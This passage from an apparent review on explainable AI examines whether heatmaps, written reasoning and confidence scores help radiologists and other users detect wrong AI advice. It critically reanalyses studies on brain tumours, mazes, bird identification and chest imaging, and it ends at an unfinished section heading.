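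Several radiologists who saw explanations tried to work out why the AI was unsure. In the most detailed example, a radiologist who had the low-performing AI and some prior experience with brain tumours found it hard to see where the tumour ended because the oedema blurred its edge. The radiologist then noticed that the AI had coloured much of the same area yellow, especially around the core of the tumour. Oedema is not part of the tumour, so the radiologist reasoned that it made sense for the AI to be "uncertain but not entirely correct here". The radiologist left that area out of the outline, even though the AI had not coloured it green.

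The heatmap drew this radiologist's attention to a doubtful area but did not show where the tumour ended, so the radiologist used medical knowledge to decide what the area was. Someone who could not tell oedema from tumour would have seen the same yellow patch but not known whether to include it.

This is the only passage in the thesis that describes how a radiologist discovered an error. Jourdan does not say how many others noticed errors, or how often radiologists noticed them without explanations. The excerpt therefore shows that a heatmap can help a radiologist notice an error, but not that this help kept the whole group from getting worse.

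Many of the radiologists' own accounts of learning were vague. One was certain of having learned something and thought it was a better sense of the difference between healthy and unhealthy tissue, but couldn't easily be more specific because "it's not like learning vocabularies". Another, who had used the high-performing AI with explanations, said it had refreshed half-forgotten knowledge and increased their confidence. People can feel more knowledgeable or confident without having improved, so the outlines are better evidence of learning.

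### How many radiologists, and how many outlines

The paper's abstract mentions 690 outlines, and TU Darmstadt repeats the number, but the methods section describes 42 radiologists who each drew 15 outlines, which makes 630. Reaching 690 would require 46 people. The researchers may have left four people out of the analysis, or the number may be a mistake, but the thesis does not explain the discrepancy. All of the main results use the 126 rounds that 42 people would have completed.

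The radiologists drew 378 of those 630 outlines with the AI and only 252 alone, and the measure of learning depends on the 252. The group sizes of 30 and 33 also count rounds, and each radiologist did three. The finding that explanations prevented false learning therefore comes from only 21 radiologists, 10 without explanations and 11 with them.

The statistical tests treat the rounds as independent, as if 126 different people had each done one. But three rounds by the same radiologist are likely to resemble each other, so the tests overstate the precision of the results. Even in the worst case, where three rounds by one person provide no more information than a single round, the difference of 0.31 between the two low-performing groups would be nearly six times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

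The small gains in the group with explanations are less certain. On the same assumption, the 0.08 rise in IoU would be about 2.7 times its standard error, still more than chance would usually produce. The rise in confidence would be only about 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

Most participants were near the start of their careers. Eighteen had less than a year of clinical experience, 16 had one to three years and eight had more. The researchers deliberately recruited novices because they make more errors and will work with such systems for longer. Participants with less experience of brain tumours changed their confidence more during a round than those with more experience (by 1.06 points on average, compared with 0.73). The difference in how much their outlines changed was smaller and not significant. This comparison counts gains and losses alike, so it does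 not show whether experience protected anyone from wrong advice. It also divides the rounds into groups of 58 and 68, but both numbers should be multiples of three if each radiologist contributed three rounds.

### A test after a few minutes, on the same scan

Rounds took 6 minutes and 43 seconds on average, and the longest took less than 14 minutes. The radiologists therefore took the post-test almost immediately after their last outline with the AI, rather than days later as Trattner recommends.

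Even between rounds, the radiologists probably regained some accuracy when they started on a new tumour. If each round had lowered a radiologist's accuracy by 0.22 and she had recovered none of it, three rounds would have lowered it by 0.66. Most of these doctors' outlines would then have had almost no overlap with the tumours, which is hard to believe. The drop also can't have come mainly from the first round, because the changes would then have varied much more than they did. Jourdan does not report separate results for each round, which could show how much of the loss remained.

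The post-test also reused a scan that the radiologists had outlined only minutes before. The AI had never advised them on this scan, so they could not copy an AI outline from memory, but they could have repeated their own. The effect of the wrong advice is more striking because so many of them drew a worse outline the second time.

The experiment had no group that drew the same five outlines without AI, so it can't show whether radiologists learned from the AI or improved through practice. Anyone might outline the first tumour slightly better after outlining three similar ones. This matters most for the claim that radiologists learned from the low-performing AI's errors. Even if the explanations only led them to ignore the AI, practice on three tumours might account for a gain of 0.08. Practice can't account for the difference between the two groups given the low-performing AI, however, because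 both had the same amount of it.

### Did the explanations show errors or general unreliability?

The radiologists who saw explanations were given a heatmap showing which parts of the scan the AI was unsure about and a figure above the scan showing how confident it was overall. These could protect people in different ways. Someone who uses the heatmap can reject the doubtful parts of an outline and keep the rest. A low confidence figure may instead lead someone to decide that the AI is no good and stop listening to it, without having found any errors.

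Both responses would prevent false learning in this experiment, since a radiologist who ignores bad advice cannot learn from it. Their effects would differ with an AI that is usually right, because people who ignore the AI would also lose its good advice. Distinguishing between the two responses would require one group that saw only the overall figure and another that saw only the heatmap. The radiologist who reasoned about oedema evidently used the heatmap, but the others may not have. The good results with the high-performing AI don't distinguish between the responses either, because its overall figure may have encouraged people to rely on it.

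### "Radiologists" or "some radiologists"

According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, "radiologists were able to learn from errors" made by the low-performing AI with explanations. The abstract and results discussion in the thesis limit this to "some radiologists", and TU Darmstadt writes of "some physicians". The narrower wording is better because the average gain was 0.08 with a standard deviation of about 0.10. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a fifth of the rounds in this group ended with a worse outline than they began with, compared with about 94% without explanations.

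Explanations therefore seem to have made false learning much less common without eliminating it. The discussion in the thesis reflects this better than the abstract does, describing false learning as significantly reduced and "in many cases" prevented.

Based on these results, Ellenrieder and colleagues suggest that hospitals could in some cases adopt an AI earlier if it explains its output, and let it improve over time. Developers often need data from real use to make an AI accurate, but hospitals are reluctant to use one that isn't accurate yet. The experiment gives some reason to think that doctors' own skills would suffer less in the meantime than without explanations. It gives no evidence about patients, and the radiologists worked from images alone, without a medical history. Heatmaps also don't always help. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*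 (2026), they led to more false diagnoses than any other type of explanation tested.

### Later work

The experiment appears not to have been replicated as of October 2026. The thesis also contains an experiment with aircraft pilots, but it examines how they performed with the AI in view. *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) studied eight radiology residents who assessed 150 chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, but it compared having no AI, AI on demand and AI built into the workflow.

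The closest supporting result comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those whose AI explained its output reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those whose AI did not. Both groups correctly identified 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. But the radiologists made these decisions with the AI's help, so the scores don't show how well they would have read the next X-ray without it.

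## How an explanation can reveal an error

The yellow patches on the heatmap in the brain-tumour experiment could help a radiologist find mistakes only if the AI was wrong more often in yellow areas than in red or green ones. Likewise, any explanation helps a user detect wrong advice only if it looks different to her when the advice is wrong.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much it helps. Suppose the insect app gets 40% of names wrong. To the volunteer, its explanations look flawed in 70% of the cases where the name is wrong and in 20% of the cases where the name is right. When she sees an explanation that looks flawed, the chance that the name is wrong is:

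$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{looks flawed}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.28}{0.40} = 0.70$$

When the explanation looks sound, the chance is:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{looks sound}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.3}{0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.12}{0.60} = 0.20$$

The table gives the same result for 100 insects.

| Explanation | Name wrong | Name right | Total | Chance of error |
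| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks flawed | 28 | 12 | 40 | 70% |
| Looks sound | 12 | 48 | 60 | 20% |
| All | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |

Now suppose that half the explanations for right names and half of those for wrong names look flawed to her. Of the 50 that look flawed, 20 would be for wrong names, so the chance of error would be 40%, the same as she could have assumed without reading any explanations.

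In the more useful case, she could keep the 60 names with sound-looking explanations and identify the other 40 insects herself. If she is right 60% of the time on her own, including on these 40, she ends up with 72 correct names, 48 from the app and 24 of her own. Either she or the app alone would have got 60 right. But she also accepts 12 wrong names with explanations that seem good to her, and these are the most likely to teach her a false rule.

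The same flawed-looking explanation is much more likely to mean an error when the AI performs poorly than when it performs well. If the app got only 5% of names wrong, a name with a flawed-looking explanation would have about a 16% chance of being wrong, so roughly five out of six warnings would be false alarms.

### The cost of checking

The volunteer will notice a flaw only if she reads the explanation and compares it with the insect, which takes effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice about that effort. People weigh the costs and benefits of following the AI against those of engaging with the task, either by doing it alone or by checking the advice. They need not be aware of doing so. In a simplified form, a check that catches every error is worthwhile when

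$$p \times v > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *v* is what the user gains by correcting an error and *c* is the cost of the check. An explanation can tip the balance by lowering *c*. If it is as hard to check as the task is to do, people have no new reason to engage.

Many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is because checking the explanations took too much effort. In one such task, people estimated the calories in food from a photograph. The AI's explanation listed the ingredients with their calories, and checking that list took about as much effort as making one's own estimate.

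To vary the effort required, the researchers gave 731 online participants a series of mazes, each with four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most of the experiments, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. This path crossed a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong and never when it was right, so anyone who traced the whole path could tell whether the suggestion was correct.

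Even so, highlighting the path made no difference to overreliance on the smallest mazes, which had 10 by 10 squares and were easy to solve without help. It made no clear difference on 25 by 25 mazes either. On 50 by 50 mazes, where tracing a highlighted path was much less work than searching for a path, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits and solved more mazes correctly than people who saw only the suggestion.

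The researchers then made the explanation harder to use without changing its content. They wrote the path out in words ("left, up, right, up"), so participants had to trace it through the maze themselves. On medium and large mazes, these participants accepted more wrong exits than those who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as those who had no explanation. The researchers recruited this group later than the others, which weakens the comparison a little, but all the participants came from the same platform, so the delay probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

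Making the flaw more obvious had the opposite effect. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. The group was small, and each person saw only a few wrong suggestions. The explanation is also odd, because a program that can turn the path blue at the right place has already detected the error and could withhold the answer. Designers of medical AI rarely have a test that can detect errors in this way.

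The reward for a correct answer also mattered. In an experiment with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. If the AI errs on one maze in four, catching every error is worth an average of 12.5 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.25 cents at the lower one. Money made only a modest difference in the film experiments of Marcoccia and colleagues, perhaps because participants had no easy way to check a half-remembered detail.

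The last experiment directly measured how much people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller sum for solving it with the suggestion plus an explanation. The researchers adjusted the smaller sum to find the amount that made the two options equally attractive. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

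These results explain when people will bother to check. But the conditions were almost ideal, because anyone who looked could see every error. The participants also never went back to solving mazes alone, so the experiments do not measure learning.

### Explanations that make the answer checkable

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Their standard is complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

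They compare a good explanation to the solution of a mathematical puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. One such puzzle is to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring that works may take a huge amount of trial and error, but checking one only requires looking at each connection. A highlighted path through a maze is similar, because the user can quickly check the path after the AI has done the slow work of finding it.

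With explanations like that, even a terrible AI does little harm. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time alone, Blake 50%, and the AI only 10%. If both can tell from the explanation whether the AI is right, they accept its correct answers and solve the rest themselves. Avery's expected accuracy is then:

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.82$$

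Blake's is 0.55 by the same calculation. The two gain little from such an AI and lose some time, but neither accepts a wrong answer from it.

Fok and Weld also reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's recommendation, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Twenty-one of the other 24 showed no such improvement. The remaining three did, but people performed just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were known. Someone who disagreed with their theory might have classified different explanations as checkable.

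Highlighting the text that supports an AI's answer lets users check some answers but not others. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects is not enough to confirm that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. The user still has to read the rest of the review, even though the highlighted words are positive and may have produced the AI's answer.

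An explanation may also cover only part of what the user needs to check. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. A path to the suggested exit proves that it can be reached, but not that it is the nearest. They predict that people would benefit only if the AI showed the shortest path to all three. Many classifications have the same structure. "Wasp: it has black and yellow bands" gives the volunteer a reason to call the insect a wasp, but no reason to prefer "wasp" to "hoverfly".

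Most explanations in practice show which features influenced an answer, but don't verify it. They can still expose a bad process, for example when an AI diagnoses lung cancer and its heatmap highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld argue that such discoveries seldom improve decisions because the AI may be wrong for a reason that looks credible, or right for a reason that looks bad. In the Bayes example, credible reasons for wrong answers lower the 70%, and bad reasons for right answers raise the 20%. The closer the two rates get, the less useful the explanation is as a warning. A user who correctly spots a bad reason still has to work out the answer.

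In some tasks, no explanation can verify the AI's answer when it is given. For example, whether a released prisoner will commit another crime depends partly on events that have not happened yet, so the AI's prediction may turn out wrong even if a judge finds its reasoning sensible.

Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree. They expect that highlighting 90% of a path would help nearly as much as highlighting all of it, because the user would have little left to do. The tumour heatmap probably worked similarly, by reducing the area a radiologist had to examine closely.

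### Evidence from radiology

If explanations expose errors, people who see explanations should reject more wrong advice. Three experiments with radiology reports and images provide some evidence on whether this happens, but none tested participants afterwards without the AI to see what they had learned.

The clearest support comes from a study of people without medical training. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, recruited 4,302 people online. Each read one sentence from a radiology report and judged whether it described something normal or abnormal. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI's label, and some also saw which words had influenced the label. One version of the AI was 89% accurate and the other 70%. At least three people judged each sentence under each condition, and the majority's judgement counted as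 the answer.

The most informative sentences are those that both the AI and most of the group without AI got wrong. When other participants saw the AI's wrong label for these sentences, the majority was right 25% of the time without explanations and 50% with them. Some explanations made the error easy to spot by showing, for instance, that the AI had treated "left" or "canal" as a sign of abnormality in some healthy ears. A participant did not need to understand the anatomy to find this suspicious. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected the wrong one also arrived at the right one. That would not be true of a tumour outline or a diagnosis.

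Explanations also helped when the AI was right about a sentence that the group without AI had misjudged, raising accuracy from 76.4% to 88.9%. So people followed good advice more and bad advice less, as one would expect if explanations for good and bad advice looked different. On sentences that the group without AI had judged correctly, explanations had no clear effect.

These figures rest on few cases. Only 184 of the 1,048 majority answers with AI concerned sentences that the group without AI had got wrong, and the AI was wrong about only some of those. The researchers also did not record what people thought before they saw the AI's label, so the errors of the group without AI serve as a proxy for the first impressions of the group with AI. The abstract says explanations are more effective when the AI is confident, but the detailed results show a clear benefit only when its confidence was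 low. The effects at high and low confidence are too close to settle which account is right. If the detailed results are right, explanations would do least to expose the errors an AI makes with confidence.

An experiment with chest X-rays seems at first to add support. The analysis covered five radiologists, who read the same 90 images in four sessions at least a month apart. Half of the images showed lung cancer. The radiologists read the images first without AI and then with what they believed were several different AI programs. In fact, researchers had chosen all the results and made 12 of them wrong, labeling four images with cancer "normal" and eight without cancer "abnormal". In the last session, a box outlined the suspicious region whenever the label was "abnormal".

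On the four images with cancer, the radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan in 2.7% of readings without AI, 33.0% with the false "normal" label, and 20.7% in the session with boxes. These four images had no boxes, because the AI had supposedly found nothing, so the drop from 33.0% to 20.7% did not come from an explanation of the wrong result. The researchers suggest that the boxes on other images saved effort, leaving radiologists with more attention for images the AI had called normal. Practice may also have helped, since the session with boxes always came last. With five radiologists and four images, the improvement amounts to only two or three readings.

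The eight false alarms are a better test, since a box did appear on them and the radiologists could examine the spot. They recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan in 51.4% of readings without AI, 86.0% with the false label alone and 80.5% with the label and the box. The last two figures do not differ significantly. The rate was also 80.5% in a session without boxes in which the researchers said they would delete the AI's results instead of keeping them on file. A box shows where the AI found something but gives no reason to think it is cancer, so radiologists could do little with it except look at the same spot again.

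Language models can explain their advice at length, which should give a doctor more to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that ends in a diagnosis.

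Overall, radiologists with the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Testing that conclusion requires looking separately at the cases where the model was wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model (or, when the model gave a list, the same diagnosis as its top suggestion). Where there are two figures, the first is for correct explanations and the second for incorrect ones.

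| Format | Followed when the model was wrong | Followed when the model was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain diagnosis | 25.0% / 30.6% | 90.1% / 81.2% |
| List of five | 63.3% / 80.0% | 87.7% / 75.0% |
| Chain of thought | 30.4% (explanation always incorrect) | 90.8% / 94.0% |

The chain of thought was much better than the list, but radiologists who read it rejected wrong diagnoses no more often than those who had the plain diagnosis. Its advantage over the plain diagnosis seems to come mostly from correct advice. Radiologists who read the chain of thought followed correct advice somewhat more often, and they received more of it, because the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The list may simply have been a bad format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others.

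The chain of thought still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It had no significant advantage when they compared only the cases where these were correct in every format or incorrect in every format, though they note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help mattered most. The figure of 30.4% comes from only four cases that 23 radiologists assessed, and the model was wrong about different cases in different formats. The trial shows that written reasoning can lead to better decisions, but it is weak evidence that doctors used the reasoning to catch mistakes.

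This may be because no wrong diagnosis in the chain-of-thought group came with a correct explanation. Such a mismatch would let the volunteer reject "wasp" by counting wings. If a model's reasoning always supports its diagnosis, the reader finds no contradiction between them and has to notice that the reasoning itself is wrong.

### Missed objects and extra workload

The chest X-ray experiment suggests that many explanations can't reveal when an AI has missed something. If the AI reports something that isn't there, it can highlight the supposed object for the user to check, but there may be nothing to highlight when it misses something. Jourdan studied this difference with licensed pilots and 222 simulated flights.

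Private pilots often fly by sight and must look out for other aircraft to keep clear of them. Three experienced pilots told the researchers that AI could help with this task. Participants watched a recorded flight through crowded airspace while a simulated AI helped them spot other aircraft. Two of the AI's six versions made no errors, two reported aircraft where there were none, and two missed aircraft that were there. In each pair, only one version gave explanations. Jourdan expected explanations to help more with false alarms than with missed aircraft, since the AI cannot give a local explanation for an aircraft it has not detected.

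The explanations significantly reduced the damage that errors did to pilots' performance and trust, but only for some types of error. They also increased mental workload, the effort a person must spend to perform a task at a given level. This extra effort is part of what Vasconcelos and colleagues call the cost of checking, and it is required even when the AI is right. It matters particularly in a cockpit, because pilots can't look out of the window while they study an explanation.

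Developers can influence which type of error a system makes. A detection system reports an object when its confidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms, while raising it does the reverse. Jourdan draws on error management theory, which holds that when some error is unavoidable, designers should bias a system towards the less harmful type. Overlooking an aircraft is worse than reporting an imaginary one, but a system that constantly reports imaginary aircraft is useless to a pilot. Some false alarms are also preferable to misses because the user can examine a false alarm and may detect the error.

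A display can also reveal some of the AI's misses if it shows more than what the AI found. For example, the tumour heatmap could show a radiologist yellow at an edge that the AI had left out, but not if the AI was fully confident in leaving it out.

### Reasons that do not report what produced the answer

Written explanations may also be unfaithful, meaning that they do not reflect how the model reached its answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models can produce such explanations, and that these are of little help in verifying the reasoning.

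Suppose the insect app calls a hoverfly a wasp because the insect is sitting on a plum, and most of the app's training photographs showed wasps on fruit. A faithful explanation would highlight the plum, and the volunteer would see at once that something was wrong. If a language model instead writes that the insect has black and yellow bands, she reads a true statement about the photograph and a familiar reason to think of wasps. This unfaithful explanation would look just as good if the insect really were a wasp, so it doesn't help her judge whether the app is wrong, and it may persuade her that the app is right.

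Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness nevertheless matters less than verifiability when someone is making a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification can still be useful if others can check it. A claim that the insect has two pairs of wings would expose the app's mistake even if the app hadn't used wings to choose the label. A complete list of the numerical weights in a large statistical model would be perfectly faithful, but few people could use it to check an answer.

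Fok and Weld's argument works best when a user can check the stated reason against something she can see or look up. A doctor who reads a plausible account of a rare disease may have no way to check it, and would have to notice that the model had relied on the wrong part of the scan. She can do that only if the explanation faithfully shows what the model used. They acknowledge that faithful explanations may also help over many decisions, because users can gradually learn where an AI does well and where it fails. A volunteer who had seen the app highlight fruit several times would know to distrust it in an orchard.

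## What users must already know to catch an error

To catch an error, a user has to compare the AI's advice or explanation with something that does not come from the AI. The volunteer could learn to distrust the app in orchards only if she found out that its labels there were wrong, perhaps because she already knew some of the insects or because an entomologist corrected her records.

She can sometimes catch the error just by looking. If the app's explanation is that wasps have two pairs of wings, she can count the wings and find only one pair, though she still relies on the app for the rule about wasps. If the explanation is the black and yellow bands, she needs to know already that many flies have them too. The rates of 70% and 20% in the Bayes example therefore depend on the reader as well as on the explanation. To someone who has never heard of hoverflies, the explanations for right and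 wrong names may look equally sound.

An entomologist has knowledge of the task. Someone who knows little about insects but understands how image classifiers learn from photographs has knowledge of AI. They might wonder whether the label depends on the plum under the insect. Someone who has used this app all summer may know from experience that it mislabels insects photographed on fruit.

Users who don't know the task will find it hard to learn from experience with a particular system, because they must recognise individual errors, or have someone point them out, before they can see a pattern. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, note that real applications rarely give people immediate feedback on a model's accuracy, if they give any. Even a good sense of how often an AI is wrong may not help much, since many of Vicente and Matute's participants had one and still repeated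 the AI's errors.

### Bird experts and non-experts

Knowledge of the task is the easiest of these to test. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) recruited 136 people, mainly through nature and conservation groups and an online platform, and gave them a short quiz on six bird species. Based on their scores, 83 counted as experts, averaging 84%, and 53 as non-experts, averaging 39%.

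Each participant then identified 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then again after seeing a species name and an explanation from an AI. The AI was an image classifier called Generating Visual Explanations, which also writes a sentence about the bird's features. It had correctly identified the birds in 86% of the candidate photographs, but the researchers chose the 12 so that half of its identifications were wrong.

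The explanation was a written sentence for some participants and three photographs of similar birds for the others. An explanation counted as right if it fitted the species the AI had named, even when that was the wrong species. A wrong sentence contained a factual error, such as giving the Cerulean Warbler a grey head. In a wrong set of photographs, at least two of the three birds were not the species the AI had named. The photographs had no species labels, so participants had to recognise the birds themselves.

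Experts kept their right answers against wrong advice more often than non-experts did, with both types of explanation. One reason may be that experts could tell when the photographs did not match the species the AI named. When the AI named the wrong species, experts kept 57% of their right answers if the photographs did not match that species, but only 29% if all three did. Whether the photographs matched made no difference for non-experts.

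When their own first answer was wrong, non-experts accepted the AI's correct answer 26 percentage points less often if the photographs didn't fit. They may have noticed that something was odd without being able to tell whether the name was wrong or only the photographs.

Even experts (people who had done well on the quiz) kept only 29% of their right answers when the AI's wrong name came with three matching photographs. Errors in the written sentences didn't alert them either, since they kept slightly fewer right answers when the sentence was wrong than when it was right. Perhaps they missed the errors because one false detail is easy to overlook in a description that otherwise fits.

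The figures for non-experts probably rest on few cases, because each person saw only six wrong names and someone who scores 39% on a quiz seldom has a correct answer to begin with. The figures also leave out every case in which a non-expert and the AI were both wrong. Spitzer and colleagues warn that non-experts could learn false information about a species from wrong explanations, but they gave participants no feedback between birds and did not test them afterwards without the AI.

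### Mathematics and machine learning

Suresh and colleagues studied whether it helps to know about AI. They tested 175 adults with 11 questions on mathematics and logic and 11 on machine learning, the methods by which AI systems learn from data. The participants then had to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, or judge which of two photographs showed the larger crowd.

For some questions, participants saw a recommendation from a neural network, either ResNet50 for the animals or MCNN, a network that counts people, for the crowds. Both networks were right on at least 72% of test images in each category, but the researchers again chose the questions so that half the recommendations were wrong.

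Wrong recommendations did a lot of damage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the questions for which the network was wrong.

| Task | Without the recommendation | With the wrong recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling animals apart | 58.0% | 21.9% |
| Comparing crowds | 71.4% | 35.4% |

People with more knowledge of mathematics or machine learning did not do significantly better on the tasks when they worked alone, so any advantage they had when recommendations were wrong is unlikely to come from knowing more about jaguars.

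The 19 people who scored high in both mathematics and machine learning resisted wrong recommendations best, though they still followed many of them. They did significantly better than every other group except people who scored high in mathematics and medium in machine learning. Among people who scored equally well in mathematics, there was no significant difference between those with low and medium scores in machine learning.

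Being good at mathematics mattered most when participants had to watch four short videos about the network and its recommendation. In that condition, among people with medium knowledge of machine learning, those who were good at mathematics rejected more wrong recommendations than those who were not. The two groups did not differ significantly when they saw only the recommendation.

One of the videos showed the network's output for the current question. For some animals, the network gave both possible answers very low and nearly equal probabilities. A viewer who is used to probabilities can see that the network is close to guessing. After watching the video, people with high scores in mathematics rejected more of these doubtful recommendations, while people with low scores accepted more of them. Most of these changes were not statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that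 the same output can make some users more doubtful and others more trusting.

Researchers can't assign mathematical ability at random, and people who have it may also be more careful or more used to tests. Suresh and colleagues therefore conclude only that mathematics and logic "may be as important as" knowledge of machine learning, which is about as much as the data support. Employers also can't find out who understands AI by asking people to rate themselves, since participants with low scores in machine learning had rated their own knowledge almost evenly across all five levels, from none to expert.

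### Experienced doctors still follow wrong advice

Doctors' years of training only partly protect them from wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. The right and wrong suggestions were for different mammograms, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the images.

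Spitzer and colleagues report that the radiologists who diagnosed 20 published cases with GPT-4 were also experienced, averaging 13.6 years in medicine. Those who read its step-by-step reasoning still followed about 30% of its wrong diagnoses. But years in medicine are a rough measure of what a doctor knows about a particular case. Twenty of the 101 radiologists specialised in the brain and nervous system and eight in the heart and chest, and *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* notes that a minority of the cases called for specialised expertise. A radiologist with 20 years of practice may know little more than a trainee about a rare disease outside her field. The doctors who believed false labels about an invented disease had no relevant knowledge to draw on.

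### When all the advice is right

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) seems to show that people with less expertise gain most from explanations. The analysis covered 222 physicians. Some were radiologists, and the others were internal or emergency medicine specialists, who have less training in reviewing X-rays. Each physician diagnosed chest X-rays with written advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. On some X-rays, a mark also showed where the problem was.

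The marks raised non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points and radiologists' accuracy by 3.4 points, but only the first gain was statistically significant. The two gains are close enough that the difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that non-radiologists benefited more.

It also can't show whether anyone can detect an error, because the advice was always correct. A physician who copied every diagnosis without looking at the X-ray would have had a perfect score. The marks may have helped non-radiologists see the problem, or they may have made the advice more persuasive. Either effect would have led to the correct diagnosis here. If the advice had been wrong, a physician who had learned to see the problem could have noticed that it was missing, but one who was merely persuaded would have made the mistake.

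### Chest images with a good model and a poor one

In a study published in *Radiology* on 11 August 2026, Taehee Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers interpret chest images from 100 patients, according to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*. The readers chose from a list of possible diagnoses, working alone in one session and with a language model in the next. One of the two models was right in 76% of cases and the other in only 27%, and both gave reasons for their suggestions.

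AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that more expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions, with an odds ratio of 0.54. The odds of accepting a suggestion are the probability of accepting it divided by the probability of not accepting it, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two situations. If less expert readers accepted 60% of wrong suggestions, for example, experts would have accepted about 45%. Readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis also accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but this effect was weaker (odds ratio 0.80).

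Better written reasons made readers less likely to reject right suggestions (0.79) and more likely to accept wrong ones (1.71). In one case, the model misdiagnosed a solitary fibrous tumour as synovial sarcoma. The researchers rated its reasons 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers were wrong at first, but all five chose the right diagnosis, a fungal infection, after reading the model's excellent reasons for it.

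These results cannot isolate the effect of giving reasons, because both models gave them and neither AuntMinnie nor RT Medical mentions a group that saw only the suggested diagnosis. The odds ratios for quality compare better reasons with worse ones. Good reasons may also accompany errors that are hard to catch anyway, since a wrong diagnosis is easier to argue for when it fits most of the evidence. RT Medical goes too far in concluding that explanations help people who can criticise them and harm those who can't. The study does support the narrower finding that experts accepted fewer wrong suggestions when reasons came with them.

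The better model, GPT-5, also depended on human expertise, because it worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while the poor model, GPT-4o, interpreted the images directly. According to AuntMinnie, the descriptions raised accuracy from 27% to 76%, but some of that improvement may have come from the change of model. A beginner who could not describe a scan correctly might have got much worse advice from GPT-5.

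### The AI's confidence as a substitute for knowledge

In the Seoul study, readers and models worked together better when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82). But a user who knows little about the task can rely on an AI's confidence only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, and many models are not. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases. The models had to rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know".

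Confident right answers earned points, confident wrong answers lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Human experts scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model scored 758. Many models gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence, and several would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. The models also differed in how well they recognised cases to leave to a radiologist. A user would therefore need experience with her model, or good test results for it, before she could use its confidence to judge when it might be wrong.

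### Those with the most to learn

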